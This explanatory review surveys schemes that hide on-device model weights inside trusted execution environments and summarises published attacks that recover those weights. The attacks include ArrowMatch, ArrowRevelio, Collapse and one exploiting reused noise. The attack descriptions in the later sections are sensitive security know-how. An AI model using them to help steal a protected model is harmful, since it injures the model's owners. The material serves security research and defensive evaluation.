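The simplest split puts a few of the model's layers in the TEE and runs the rest outside it. Designers have disagreed about which parts matter most. DarkneTZ hides the last layer, Serdab the first few, and SOTER a random fifth of the layers. Magnitude hides the 1% of weights furthest from zero.

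*No Privacy Left Outside* tested all four designs against a thief who starts with a public model. The thief copies in every exposed weight, as in the two-stage attack described earlier, but the hidden part keeps the public model's weights instead of starting empty. The thief then fine-tunes the result on the protected model's answers to a limited number of queries.

The researchers ran this attack on three image-recognition models, each with four data sets. The table's middle column gives the thief's average accuracy as a multiple of the black-box baseline. The last column gives the share of the calculation that the TEE would have to do to bring the thief's accuracy down to that baseline.

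| What the TEE hides | Thief's accuracy compared with baseline | Share of calculation needed in the TEE |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4.28 times | – |
| Last layer (DarkneTZ) | 3.92 times | 82% |
| First four layers (Serdab) | 4.03 times | 95% |
| Largest 1% of weights (Magnitude) | 3.91 times | 91% |
| Random 20% of layers (SOTER) | 3.76 times | 95% |

In one case, a model called ResNet18 sorted small photos into ten categories. The thief's copy was right 95.9% of the time with no protection and 87.6% with the last layer hidden, compared with a baseline of 19.9%.

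Hiding more layers eventually works, but by then nearly the whole model is in the TEE and the split saves very little. The amount that must be hidden also varies unpredictably. For another model, AlexNet, hiding the final layers reached the baseline with 39% of the calculation in the TEE on two data sets, but took 100% on the other two. A developer would have to attack each new model to find out how much of it to hide.

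The researchers say the weakness arises because developers train the model on private data before splitting it, so training has already adjusted all the weights, including the ones they then expose.

How well hiding part of a language model protects it seems to depend on how much data the thief has. In the tests for TransLinkGuard, Li and colleagues gave the thief 1% of the training data, and hiding the last layer of LLaMA2-7B cut the thief's score on school mathematics from 42.7% to 3.2%. In the tests for CoreGuard, Li and colleagues gave the thief all the training data for the task, and hiding the last layer of a newer model, LLaMA3-8B, only cut the score from 53.1% to 51.3%.

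### Training the secret part separately

*No Privacy Left Outside* also proposes an alternative, TEESlice, which splits the model before training it. The developer builds the model like this:

1. Take a public model as the backbone and leave its weights unchanged.
2. Attach many small "slices" to it. Each slice takes the output of one backbone layer, processes it and feeds the result into a nearby layer. A slice is 18 times smaller than the layer it feeds.
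3. Train the slices on the private data, along with a number for each slice that measures how much it matters.
4. Remove the least important slices and retrain. Repeat this for as long as accuracy stays within 1% of an ordinary model's.

On the device, the slices run in the TEE and the backbone's large multiplications run on the GPU. The device's owner can read the backbone, but everything in it is already public.

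The values that pass between the TEE and the GPU could still reveal the slices, so the TEE masks them. To send an input h to a backbone layer with weights W, the TEE adds a random mask r. The GPU returns (h + r)W, which equals hW + rW, and the TEE subtracts rW. It uses each mask only once, a method called a one-time pad. Because r doesn't depend on the user's input, the provider can calculate rW in advance.

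The TEE can also catch an owner who tampers with the GPU's results. Beforehand, it picks a random column of numbers, s, and stores Ws. When the GPU returns hW, the TEE checks that (hW)s equals h(Ws), which takes far less work than repeating the multiplication.

On the same image models, TEESlice held the thief to 1.23 times the baseline while running an average of 4.95% of the calculation in the TEE. Accuracy fell by an average of 0.34%, excluding AlexNet, which gained from a better backbone. On a desktop PC with Intel's SGX, ResNet18 processed about 8 images a second entirely inside the TEE, between 47 and 65 with TEESlice, and 289 with no protection. TEESlice was therefore much faster than using the TEE alone, but still four to six times slower than an unprotected model.

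TEESlice does badly by CoreGuard's measure. When Li and colleagues tried its approach on language models, the thief reached 9.59 times the baseline, about the same as with no protection (9.58). The thief in their test wants the model's general abilities, which are mostly in the exposed backbone. This matters a great deal to a company such as Apple that trains its own base model, but much less to one that uses a public checkpoint as the backbone, because the thief could have downloaded that anyway.

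### Multiplying with scrambled weights

A company that also wants to hide its base model can scramble the weights. Zhou and colleagues describe the pattern that most scrambling schemes follow. Here X is the input and W is a secret table of weights.

1. The TEE releases a scrambled table, O(W).
2. The fast chip outside computes X·O(W).
3. The TEE undoes the effect of the scrambling on the result and recovers XW.

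The most obvious way to scramble W is to add a random number to every weight. If M is the table of random numbers, the scrambled table is O(W) = W + M. The chip returns XW + XM, and the TEE subtracts XM. With suitable random numbers this is very safe, because any value in the scrambled table could come from almost any weight.

It is also pointless. M is the same size as W, so working out XM takes exactly as many multiplications as XW. In a model with a width of 4,096, such as LLaMA 7B, that is 16.8 million multiplications per token for a single table. The TEE might as well calculate XW itself and ignore the fast chip. Nor can it prepare XM in advance, because X depends on what the user types. (TEESlice avoids this problem because it masks the inputs and leaves the backbone's weights readable.)

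### Four cheap building blocks

Scrambling is useful only if undoing it takes much less work than the original multiplication. Zhou and colleagues found that seven published schemes use only four methods, alone or in combination. The last column of this table gives the TEE's work per token for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix.

| Method | O(W) | How the TEE recovers XW | Work per token |
|---|---|---|---|
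| Permutation: reorder the columns | WΠ | Put the columns of the result back in order | Copying only |
| Scaling: multiply each column by a secret number | WD | Divide each column by its number | 4,096 divisions |
| Sparse mask: change a few weights (here 1%) | W + S | Subtract XS | About 168,000 multiplications |
| Low-rank mask: add the product of two thin tables (here 8 columns each) | W + AB<sup>T</sup> | Subtract (XA)B<sup>T</sup> | About 65,500 multiplications |

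The first two methods work equally well on rows. A low-rank mask has the same form as the LoRA add-ons in Chrome, but here the added numbers are noise.

Designers can combine the methods, though there is a limit to what they gain. Two reorderings in a row are just another reordering, and two scalings are another scaling. Adding a few sparse masks together gives another sparse mask, and the same goes for low-rank masks. Zhou and colleagues prove that every efficient combination therefore reduces to

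O(W) = (W + S + L)DΠ

where L is a low-rank mask. A designer who stacks ten of these steps ends up with the same kind of disguise as one who uses each method once. Most use fewer. Six of the seven schemes rely on a single method, and the seventh, ArrowCloak, combines three. The shared form also let the researchers design one attack for the whole family.

### Reordering the weights

TransLinkGuard uses permutation. It reorders the rows of each weight table, and the TEE reorders the inputs to match. This small table has three rows and two columns:

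| | Original W | Scrambled W |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | (2, 0) | (5, 1) |
| Row 2 | (1, 4) | (2, 0) |
| Row 3 | (5, 1) | (1, 4) |

Suppose the input is x = (1, 2, 3). The correct output is 1 × (2, 0) + 2 × (1, 4) + 3 × (5, 1) = (19, 11).

The scrambled table has the original rows in the order 3, 1, 2. Someone who copies it and feeds in the same x gets 1 × (5, 1) + 2 × (2, 0) + 3 × (1, 4) = (12, 13), which is wrong. The TEE stores the order and rearranges the input to match, into (3, 1, 2). The chip then computes 3 × (5, 1) + 1 × (2, 0) + 2 × (1, 4) = (19, 11), the correct result.

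In symbols, a table of zeros and ones, π, rearranges the input, and its transpose π<sup>T</sup> rearranges the rows of W. The two cancel out:

(xπ)(π<sup>T</sup>W) = xW

Three rows have only six possible orders. For 4,096 rows, the number of possible orders has about 13,000 digits, so nobody will find the right one by guessing. But the numbers inside each row haven't changed, and later attacks take advantage of that.

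Each transformer layer (a group of several weight tables) has its own secret order. The TEE therefore has to take the output of one layer and rearrange it for the next. If it did only that, the owner could compare what went in with what came out and read off the order. TransLinkGuard prevents this by having the TEE step in twice near the end of each layer:

1. The TEE receives the intermediate values a, adds a fresh random mask m, and puts the sum in a secret order.
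2. The GPU multiplies the result by the layer's last weight table, W<sub>b</sub>, whose rows are in the same order. It gets aW<sub>b</sub> + mW<sub>b</sub>.
3. The TEE subtracts mW<sub>b</sub>, finishes the layer's remaining small calculations and rearranges the output for the next layer.

The owner never sees the same values both before and after the rearrangement. A thief could try to train a replacement for everything the TEE does here, but would also have to relearn W<sub>b</sub>. Li and colleagues estimate that these tables hold about a third of the model's weights.

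#### How well it worked

Across five models, a thief with 1% of the training data averaged 1.01 times the baseline accuracy with TransLinkGuard and 2.50 times without protection. These ratios look small because many of the tasks have only two or three possible answers, so even the baseline thief gets a lot right. The two largest models had harder tasks, and their scores, averaged in the same way, were 1.2 times the baseline with TransLinkGuard and 15.7 times without protection.

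The thief who tried to train a replacement for the TEE did slightly better. This thief's copy of LLaMA2-7B scored 5.3% on school mathematics, while the baseline was 1.0% and the unprotected model scored 42.7%.

In all these tests the baseline thief knew only the model's architecture, but the baseline thief in *No Privacy Left Outside* started from a public model. Because the baselines differ, TransLinkGuard's lower ratio (1.01, compared with 1.23 for TEESlice) doesn't show that it is safer.

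The TEE did less than 0.1% of the model's arithmetic, and accuracy changed by at most 0.02 percentage points. However, Li and colleagues counted operations and didn't time the system on a real device. Their count also leaves out mW<sub>b</sub>, which they assume the provider or the TEE calculates beforehand. Each new mask needs its own mW<sub>b</sub>, which takes as much work to calculate as the multiplication the TEE was meant to avoid. A phone that is offline for a long time would use up any stored values and then have to calculate more itself or reuse old noise. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026) is about the weaknesses of such shortcuts.

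### Reducing traffic with the TEE

Moving data in and out of a TEE also takes time. CoreGuard, a later design from Li's group, tries to do this as rarely as possible. For LLaMA3-8B and a 128-token input, Li and colleagues give these figures for producing one token:

| Design | Transfers | Data moved |
|---|---|---|
| ShadowNet | 448 | 1.31 GB |
| TransLinkGuard | 155 | 636 MB |
| CoreGuard | 5 | 20.5 MB |

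ShadowNet, an earlier scrambling scheme for image models, needs two transfers for each of the model's 224 weight tables. At about 1 GB per second, a typical speed for TrustZone according to the paper, moving data would take the three designs roughly 1.3, 0.6 and 0.02 seconds per token.

These times are probably overestimates for most of an answer, because they are based on processing all 128 tokens again for each new one. Language-model software normally stores the earlier results and processes only the newest token, which would greatly reduce the data transferred after the first token. The number of transfers would stay the same, though, and each one interrupts the GPU.

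CoreGuard avoids most of the transfers. TransLinkGuard needs the TEE after every layer because each layer has a different order. CoreGuard uses one secret order for all the protected layers and also rearranges the columns of the tables that produce each layer's output. In the earlier example, swapping the two columns of W would turn the output (19, 11) into (11, 19). Each layer's output is then already in the right order for the next layer, so the TEE has to rearrange the values only once, for the first protected layer. It hides the order with a one-time mask, as before.

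The designers put this step halfway through the model. The layers after it all use the same secret order, so they work together once they have a correctly ordered input, and a thief only has to connect the two halves. Retraining a single layer might be enough if the step came at the start or end, but with the step in the middle, the thief has to rebuild about half of the model.

Without the TEE, CoreGuard's locked models scored 0% on every task. A thief who fine-tuned them with all the training data for a task scored, on average, 1.17 times as high as one who started with an untrained network, so the locked weights were hardly more useful than random ones as a starting point. Running the later layers entirely inside the TEE gave almost the same result (1.18), but it put up to 48% of the arithmetic in the TEE, compared with about 0.001% or less for CoreGuard.

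TransLinkGuard did slightly better in the same test, at 1.07. CoreGuard also relies on one secret order, so anyone who works it out can unlock every protected layer. Li and colleagues argue that calculating the order from the values that enter and leave the TEE amounts to solving Learning With Errors, a problem cryptographers consider very hard. That argument doesn't cover finding the order in other ways, such as by comparing the weights with a public model's.

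### Masking every weight

A low-rank mask can change every number in a table but takes very little space to store. Suppose the table W has the rows (3, 1) and (1, 3), and the secret factors are A = (1, 2) and B = (3, −1). Multiplying each number in A by each number in B gives a mask with the rows (3, −1) and (6, −2). Adding the mask to W gives a scrambled table with the rows (6, 0) and (7, 1).

For the input (1, 1), the chip returns (13, 1). The TEE multiplies the input by A to get 1 + 2 = 3, then multiplies B by 3 to get (9, −3). It subtracts this from the chip's result to get (4, 4), the correct answer. With only two rows this saves nothing, but at a width of 4,096, two thin tables totaling 65,536 numbers can mask 16.8 million weights.

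Xiong, Sun and colleagues use this method in *LoRO* because they found a statistical weakness in earlier schemes. With an attack that exploits this weakness, a thief reached at least 3.37 times the baseline against the best existing methods they tested. The thief reached 0.94 times the baseline against LoRO, so the exposed weights gave no advantage.

Storing a separate mask for every layer would take gigabytes of secure memory. LoRO generates all the masks from a few basic factors, which reduces this to tens of megabytes, roughly the amount of secure memory phone makers already set aside. Because the masks share these factors, they are related across layers. Zhou and colleagues have since attacked LoRO, along with other schemes.

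LoRO took 1.49 times as long as an unprotected model on average, while running the model inside a TEE that can't use a fast chip took 112 times as long. TZ-LLM, which can use one, slowed text generation by less than 5%. LoRO and TZ-LLM ran on different hardware, but if phone makers adopt something like TZ-LLM, there will be much less reason to use a scheme like LoRO, which is slower and harder to prove safe.

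*LoREnc* (2026) applies low-rank methods to a base model with LoRA add-ons. It withholds some weights from the base model and distributes them in protected form with the add-ons, so that only authorised users can restore the model. The keys stay in a trusted execution environment (TEE). The paper claims only "practical empirical resistance" to known ways of recovering weights, and does not cover physical attacks or leaked keys.

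### Keeping the secret part on a server

The schemes described so far all leave the secret inside a machine the thief owns. *SLIP* (Refael, Hakim and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping the secret on the provider's server while the user's device does most of the arithmetic.

SLIP uses the singular value decomposition to write a weight table as a sum of simple tables, ranked by size. For example, the table with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of a larger table with rows (2, 2) and (2, 2) and a smaller one with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The server keeps the larger table, and the device gets the smaller one.

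For the input (1, 2), the correct output is (5, 7). The two machines calculate it together:

1. Beforehand, the server picks a random mask, say (10, 4), and multiplies it by the device's part of the table. It stores the result, (6, −6).
2. The server adds the mask to the input and sends (11, 6) to the device.
3. The device multiplies this by its own part and returns (5, −5).
4. The server subtracts (6, −6), which leaves (−1, 1).
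5. The server multiplies the original input by its secret part, gets (6, 6), and adds the two results. This gives (5, 7).

Without the mask, the owner could collect enough inputs and outputs to solve for the secret part. The real system uses arithmetic in which numbers wrap around at a fixed limit, like hours on a clock, so every masked value is equally likely. It also has to keep more than one of the simple tables secret. Each table has its own direction at right angles to all the others, so the owner could work out a single missing direction from the rest.

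#### What the proof covers

*SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) proves that a device owner who follows the procedure learns nothing from the exchange except the model's inputs and outputs. A second version of the procedure also detects false results sent back by the owner, with a tiny chance of missing them.

Both proofs are about the messages and assume that the split is "safe", meaning that a thief with the part on the device can do no better than one with black-box access. Refael and colleagues support this assumption with experiments. When they removed fewer than ten of the simple tables from some types of weight table in one of the model's blocks, the model's predictions became hundreds of times worse on a standard measure. They also tried to repair the exposed part of Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, by fine-tuning it on a public set of instructions. The repair failed when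 92% to 97.5% of the model was on the device, but it became easier as they exposed more.

In the experiment, the thief didn't have a closely related public model. If the protected model was fine-tuned from a public checkpoint, the missing part may closely resemble the same part of the checkpoint, and the thief could try using that part instead.

#### What it costs in communication

The server and the device have to exchange data for every table that SLIP splits. Refael and colleagues estimated the delay for a simplified version of Llama 2 with 70 of its 224 tables split:

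| Part of the work | Milliseconds |
|---|---|
| Calculation on the device | 150.34 |
| Transfer over the network | 71.31 |
| Calculation on the server | 0.66 |

These figures were calculated rather than measured, and the middle one is much too low because it includes the assumed 35-millisecond network delay only once. The device and the server must exchange data for each split table. Seventy exchanges would add about 2.5 seconds to every token, or four minutes to a 100-token answer. Some tables could share an exchange, but even 40 exchanges would take 1.4 seconds per token. The paper also understates the amount of data. Its formula gives 18.5 million numbers for a 32-token input, ten times the figure in its results, and sending them would take about three seconds on the assumed connection.

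Refael and colleagues put the server's share of the work at 1.5% of all operations. That figure excludes preparing the masks, which they acknowledge takes a lot of computation.

SLIP with a remote server also can't work offline, and the server sees the user's input. In return, the provider regains some of the control it has over a cloud model. SLIP's main remaining attraction is lower server costs. Refael and colleagues note that a TEE on the device could hold the secret part instead, which would avoid the network delays, but then the thief would again have physical access to the hardware that holds the secret.

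### Computing on encrypted weights

Cryptography offers stronger guarantees than scrambling, but it is far slower. In the TransLinkGuard paper, Li and colleagues say that inference under homomorphic encryption is orders of magnitude slower than ordinary inference.

In multi-party computation, several computers jointly compute a result while each sees only random-looking pieces of the secret. The computers must exchange messages throughout, so the method doesn't suit a model that should answer quickly or work offline. Refael and colleagues add that most research on both methods aims to protect the user's data from others, whereas local deployment requires protecting the provider's weights from the user.

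Cryptographic obfuscation would in theory be ideal. It turns a program into one that gives the same answers but reveals nothing else about how it works, so a provider could give users the obfuscated model. Jain and colleagues cite an estimate for a program that only checks whether 32 bits are all ones. Obfuscating it would take 23.5 minutes, and the result would take up 11.6 GB and need 77 seconds to run.

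## Have the scrambling schemes withstood attack?

The schemes have mostly failed. In 2025 and 2026, researchers recovered working models from every existing low-cost scrambling scheme they tested, including TransLinkGuard and LoRO. The stolen copies did almost as well as copies of unprotected models. Most of these attacks rely on the public checkpoint that the owner fine-tuned, and a thief has no such checkpoint if the company trained its model privately from scratch. One attack needs no public model, but it works only on schemes that reuse stored noise.

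### ArrowMatch: recognising weights by their direction

Each column of a weight table has a length and a direction, like an arrow. A column of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on a flat sheet of paper. The columns in BERT-Base, a small language model from Google, have at least 768 numbers each, but length and direction mean the same thing for them.

Reordering the columns doesn't change the direction of any arrow, and multiplying a column by a secret number only makes its arrow longer or shorter. In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues pointed out that fine-tuning hardly changes the directions either, because a fine-tuned model keeps most of what the public model it was built from had learned.

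They measured this with cosine distance, which is 0 for two arrows that point the same way and 1 for two at right angles. A fine-tuned column was on average 0.0006, or about 2 degrees, from the public column it came from. The next most similar public column was 0.80 away, or about 78 degrees, so a thief can hardly mistake one column for another.

Suppose a public model has three columns of two numbers each, and an owner fine-tunes it:

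| Column | Public checkpoint | Private model | Direction before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 0) | (4, 0.1) | 0° and 1° |
| B | (3, 3) | (3.1, 3) | 45° and 44° |
| C | (0, 5) | (0.1, 5) | 90° and 89° |

The owner then puts the private columns in the order C, A, B and multiplies them by 2, 3 and 0.5. The device holds (0.2, 10), (12, 0.3) and (1.55, 1.5). These arrows still point at 89, 1 and 44 degrees, so the thief can tell that they are C, A and B even though the numbers have changed.

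The thief then scales each arrow to the length of its public match, which gives (0.10, 5.00), (4.00, 0.10) and (3.05, 2.95). These are very close to the private columns, and they include the small turns that the owner's training added. The thief took only the order and the approximate lengths from the public model.

ArrowMatch, the attack that Wang and colleagues built on this idea, does the same for every column of every table, then fine-tunes the result on less than 1% of the original training data to correct the lengths.

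The researchers tested it on BERT-Base, two sizes of GPT-2 (an older OpenAI model) and ViT-Base, which classifies images. They used four text datasets, three image datasets and five scrambling schemes: SOTER, TSQP, TransLinkGuard, Tempo and ShadowNet. On average, the thief reached 1.67 times the black-box baseline, compared with 1.70 times when the model had no protection. When the task was sorting photos into 100 categories, the thief's copy of a model protected by TransLinkGuard was right 89.9% of the time, compared with 92.8% for a copy of an unprotected model and 44.1% for the baseline.

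Wang and colleagues also tried the attack that earlier designers had often used to test their own schemes, in which the thief fine-tunes the scrambled weights without unscrambling them first. The thief reached only 0.64 times the baseline, which means that scrambled weights are a worse starting point than no stolen weights. A designer who ran only this test would have concluded that the scheme worked.

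CoreGuard wasn't among the five schemes because it scrambles weights in the same way as TransLinkGuard, which suggests that it is just as vulnerable.

Two of the five schemes had features that might have helped. SOTER keeps a fifth of the weights inside the TEE, but the thief still reached 1.68 times the baseline. TSQP addresses the cause of the problem by training the private model to be unlike its public ancestor, but this lowered the figure only to 1.64. Pushing the two models further apart would have made the private one less accurate. An owner fine-tunes a public model to keep its abilities, and keeping them seems to require keeping most of its directions too.

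### ArrowCloak: turning the arrows

Wang and colleagues proposed a repair in the same paper. Their scheme, ArrowCloak, adds a different multiple of one secret vector to every column. If w<sub>i</sub> is a private column, the device gets

p<sub>i</sub>w<sub>i</sub> + q<sub>i</sub>v

where p<sub>i</sub> and q<sub>i</sub> are secret numbers and v is the shared vector, which ArrowCloak makes by mixing the table's own columns. It then shuffles the results. Adding v turns each arrow, and because v is the same for the whole table, the TEE needs only one small multiplication to correct the output.

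The repair, ArrowCloak, stopped the ArrowMatch attack. Against it, the thief averaged 1.10 times the baseline overall and 0.90 times on GPT2-XL, the largest model tested. The scrambled columns were nearly as far from their public originals as random columns were.

ArrowCloak was also reasonably fast. On a PC with Intel's SGX, GPT2-XL took 6.4 seconds per input with ArrowCloak, compared with 23.3 seconds when run entirely inside the TEE and 4.3 seconds with a similar design that leaves the weights readable.

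Wang and colleagues also gave a theoretical reason to trust the scheme, based on the Learning With Errors problem. In that problem, someone has to recover secret numbers from equations whose answers contain small random errors. They rewrote the relation between the public, private and scrambled weights as a set of such equations, with the changes from fine-tuning as the errors. They checked that these changes were large enough and followed a bell curve, as the errors in Learning With Errors do. If the argument were right, recovering the weights would be as hard as breaking some modern encryption.

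### ArrowRevelio: removing the shared vector

The argument stood for about a year, until *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (Liu, Ouyang et al., August 2026) showed that its logic is backwards. To show that a scheme is as hard to break as Learning With Errors is to solve, a designer must prove that any fast method of breaking the scheme would also solve Learning With Errors. Wang and colleagues showed only that their scheme's equations can be written in a similar form. A special case of a hard problem can still be easy. For example, solving systems of polynomial equations is very hard in general, but 3x = 12 is such a system and is easy to solve.

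ArrowCloak also differs from Learning With Errors in its details. In Learning With Errors, the known numbers in the equations are random and independent of the errors, whereas in ArrowCloak both depend on the same private weights. The step that rounds the weights to whole numbers also multiplies only one side of the equation by a large factor. According to Liu and colleagues, another paper, *MOSAIC*, had found a flaw in the argument at the end of July but didn't try to break the scheme.

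A scheme can be secure even if its proof is flawed, so Liu and colleagues looked for a practical attack on ArrowCloak. They found that its weakness is the single vector v that all the columns of a table share, which is also what makes the scheme efficient.

For example, suppose the three arrows from the earlier example have a third coordinate, and v points straight up. After scrambling, the device might hold (0.2, 10, 300), (12, 0.3, 100) and (1.55, 1.5, 600). All three point almost straight up, so comparing their directions with the public ones doesn't help. But anyone who realises that the mask is purely vertical can ignore the third coordinate, and the other two coordinates are exactly what ArrowMatch used.

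In a real model, the direction of v is unknown. The attack, called ArrowRevelio, finds it with the singular value decomposition, which researchers also used to find the width of OpenAI's models. Every column contains some of v, in varying amounts, so the scrambled columns differ most along v. Three columns would be too few to locate it accurately, but a real table has hundreds or thousands. In the worst table that Liu and colleagues checked, their estimate was off by 0.032 degrees.

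The attack then removes that direction from both the scrambled and the public columns and pairs up what is left. After pairing them, it can estimate how much of v each column contains, subtract it and correct the length. The attack needs one copy of the scrambled weights and the public checkpoint. Unlike ArrowMatch, it needs no training data or queries to the model.

For the three classifiers in the tests, the recovered copies did about as well as the originals:

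| Model and task | Columns matched correctly | Original's accuracy | Copy's accuracy | Inputs on which they agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, photos in 100 categories | 99.95% | 92.37% | 90.78% | 94.39% |
| BERT-Base, positive or negative reviews | 100% | 91.63% | 91.86% | 99.54% |
| GPT-2, positive or negative reviews | 100% | 90.83% | 91.06% | 97.94% |

The attack matched between 99.92% and 100% of the columns in each of the study's six models. The lowest figure was for a model that outlines polyps in medical images, and the output of the attack's copy of it still agreed with the original's 98.35% of the time. Two of the six models were versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Their copies drew the same main subject as the originals from the same prompt but got details such as accessories and backgrounds wrong. Liu and colleagues suggest that small errors in the weights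 may build up over the many steps of producing a picture.

The BERT result also refutes the last part of the theoretical argument. The changes from fine-tuning passed the statistical checks in all 73 of the model's protected tables, as the argument required, but Liu and colleagues still recovered the model with an attack that took about 12 seconds.

#### Would more shared vectors help?

An obvious fix is to mask each column with a mixture of several shared vectors instead of one. Liu and colleagues tried this on BERT-Base, whose columns they could mask in up to 768 independent directions. The last column of this table compares the computation the TEE needs to remove the masks with what it would need to do all the protected multiplications itself.

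| Shared vectors | Inputs on which copy and original agree | TEE's work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.54% | 0.2% |
| 64 | 95.53% | 12.5% |
| 128 | 90.02% | 25% |
| 256 | 74.43% | 50% |
| 512 | 48.05% | 100% |

With 512 vectors the copy is useless, since the task has only two answers and guessing would agree about half the time. But by then the TEE does as much arithmetic as it would without any help from the fast chip, so there is no reason to scramble the weights. (These are counts of operations, and real running times would depend on the hardware.)

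The middle rows make the protection look stronger than it is. Even with 512 vectors, the attack put 99.98% of the columns in the right order without any training data. A thief with training data could fine-tune a damaged copy and would probably recover some of the lost performance.

### Collapse: one attack for the whole family

ArrowMatch and ArrowRevelio each exploit a particular kind of scrambling. In September 2026, Zhou and colleagues published Collapse, a single attack on all the kinds that take little computation. It relies on what each of the schemes' four operations leaves unchanged. Reordering and scaling never mix columns. Changing 1% of the weights leaves the other 99% readable. A low-rank mask, of which ArrowCloak's shared vector is the simplest case, hides each column in only a few directions and leaves it fully exposed in the rest.

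Collapse also takes advantage of the fact that some schemes, including LoRO and ArrowCloak, change their secrets every so often. They do this so that a thief can't keep studying the same disguise, but each change gives the thief another disguised copy of the same weights. Anything the copies have in common probably comes from the weights, since only the disguise has changed.

1. The attack compares several copies to work out which columns correspond.
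2. It uses four of them to separate the low-rank masks, which change from copy to copy, from the weights underneath.
3. It matches the columns to the public checkpoint by direction, as ArrowMatch does. Single weights that disagree unusually strongly with the checkpoint are probably ones that the owner altered, so it replaces them with the public values.
4. It fine-tunes the result on at most 1% of the original training data.

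Zhou and colleagues conclude that changing the secrets more often can make a model easier to steal. This happens because each disguise hides only part of the weights. In cryptography, by contrast, experts usually advise changing keys often, since a new key normally limits what an attacker can learn.

They tested Collapse on BERT-Base, ViT-Base and two Qwen2.5 language models from Alibaba, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. These are the average accuracies of the thief's copies over ten combinations of model and task:

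| Protection | Thief's average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 91.1% |
| NNSplitter (changes a few weights) | 90.5% |
| LoRO (low-rank mask) | 90.6% |
| TSQP (scaling) | 90.5% |
| TransLinkGuard (reordering) | 90.6% |
| ArrowCloak (low-rank mask, scaling and reordering) | 90.3% |
| All four operations together | 90.0% |
| Black-box baseline | 62.5% |

The thief reached 1.45 times the baseline against the five published schemes, almost the same as the 1.46 times reached with no protection. TransLinkGuard, LoRO and ArrowCloak had all reported results close to their own baselines. Combining all four operations hardly helped.

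The baseline thief did surprisingly badly, even though it starts from the public checkpoint. After fine-tuning on up to about 670 labelled film reviews, the larger Qwen model correctly classified only 69.5% of reviews as positive or negative, when guessing would get half right. If a more skilful thief could do better with the same data, stolen weights would help a thief less than these ratios suggest. That wouldn't change the comparison with an unprotected model, which is the evidence against the schemes.

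The researchers scrambled the weights using each scheme's method, and didn't attack complete systems running on phones. They also kept the few altered weights the same in every copy. They describe a way to handle a scheme that also changes those weights from copy to copy, but give no measurements for it.

#### An extension, and what its designers claim for it

Zhou and colleagues also proposed a stronger scheme. It mixes the original columns in small groups, so that every column on the device combines at least two of them and none has a single public counterpart. It does the same to the rows. In their prototype, this took 903 milliseconds for one block of BERT-Base, about as long as ArrowCloak's 923.

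On average, Collapse did no better against this scheme than the baseline thief. Its results ranged from 0.78 times the baseline on two tasks to 1.31 times on another. Some of that variation may be noise, since the baseline for the task with the highest ratio was barely above guessing.

The researchers tested the scheme only against the existing version of Collapse, which looks for single columns, and they "do not claim the universal security" of their design. Their caution is justified because ArrowCloak also brought the known attack down to about the baseline before someone wrote an attack for it. The obvious next step for an attacker is to look for pairs of public columns instead of single ones, and nobody has yet reported how hard that is.

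GroupCover, an older scheme, mixes larger groups of columns, which puts a much heavier load on the TEE. Wang and colleagues say it hides the directions, but they left it out of their tests because of that load. Zhou and colleagues point to a likely weakness. GroupCover groups columns by similarity, so a thief with the public checkpoint may be able to guess which columns belong together.

Designers continue to propose new schemes, including MirageNet and SLIM, which was presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Liu's and Zhou's teams attacked neither scheme.

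### An attack on reused noise

All the attacks so far compare scrambled weights with public ones. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, published in February 2026, instead targets the random noise that hides TransLinkGuard's secret order from the device's owner.

The TEE has to subtract the effect of that noise, which is slow to calculate if the noise is new for every request. For LLaMA-3 8B on a server with SGX, the researchers found that a user with a 128-token prompt would wait 187 seconds for the first token.

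A shortcut reduces the wait to 3.6 seconds. When the system starts up, the TEE prepares a few noise vectors, say ten, and stores the effect of each. For each request, it mixes the vectors in new random proportions and mixes their stored effects in the same proportions. The noise looks different every time, and the storage needed is about 0.7 MB per layer instead of 224 MB for the full weight table.

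But all of that noise is built from the same ten vectors, so it covers only ten directions, while the values it hides have 14,336 coordinates. An attacker who collects slightly more than ten samples can identify those directions and filter them out, much as ArrowRevelio filters out the shared vector. The attacker can then feed in simple known values and see where the TEE moves each one, which reveals the secret order and lets the attacker unscramble the weights.

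This took 6.2 minutes per layer for LLaMA-3 8B, or a little over three hours for all 32 layers. For a version of Llama with 405 billion parameters, it took about 100 minutes per layer. The attack recovers the order exactly, so the unlocked copy of the smaller model was as accurate as the original. The copy also ran at 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version, because it no longer had to wait for the TEE.

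Storing more noise vectors makes the attack take proportionally longer, but it still succeeds every time. A TEE with 128 MB of memory also has room for at most about 56 vectors per layer. The same flaw let the researchers recognise the hidden checks that SOTER and TSQP use to detect tampering, so an attacker could answer those checks correctly and falsify everything else.

The researchers tested the attack only on simulations of the schemes. Their attacker also has to send chosen values into the TEE, whereas ArrowRevelio just reads what is already on the device. The attack breaks the shortcut, but a provider could still safely use TransLinkGuard's original idea, with new noise each time. The first token would then take three minutes, and few users would wait that long.

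### Which models these attacks can reach

The success rates of the three attacks that match columns come from a narrow range of tests. The largest language model tested had 1.5 billion parameters, about half as many as Apple's standard on-device model, and nearly all the tasks were classification. A copy that sorts reviews correctly might still go wrong over several paragraphs of text if small errors build up, as they seem to in the image generators, but none of these studies tested that.

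Size alone probably won't protect larger models, though. Liu and colleagues' analysis predicts that the shared vector becomes easier to find as weight tables get wider, if a few conditions hold, and their measurements on smaller models were consistent with those conditions. Compression might matter more, because rounding weights to two or four bits turns the arrows a little. None of the three papers measures by how much, but the arrows could turn a lot before closing the gap between 2 and 78 degrees.

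The most important assumption is that the thief has the exact public checkpoint the protected model was derived from. Two models can do the same job with completely different weights. When Liu and colleagues repeated their attack on GPT-2 using a separately trained checkpoint with the same architecture, they matched only 0.09% of the columns, and the copy's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 51.8%, about the same as guessing.

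Finding the right ancestor may not be difficult, because the attacker can try each public model of the right shape and see which one produces clear matches. In the GPT-2 test, the true ancestor scored 0.80 on a measure of how clear the matches were and the other checkpoint scored 0.009, although a real search would involve more than two candidates.

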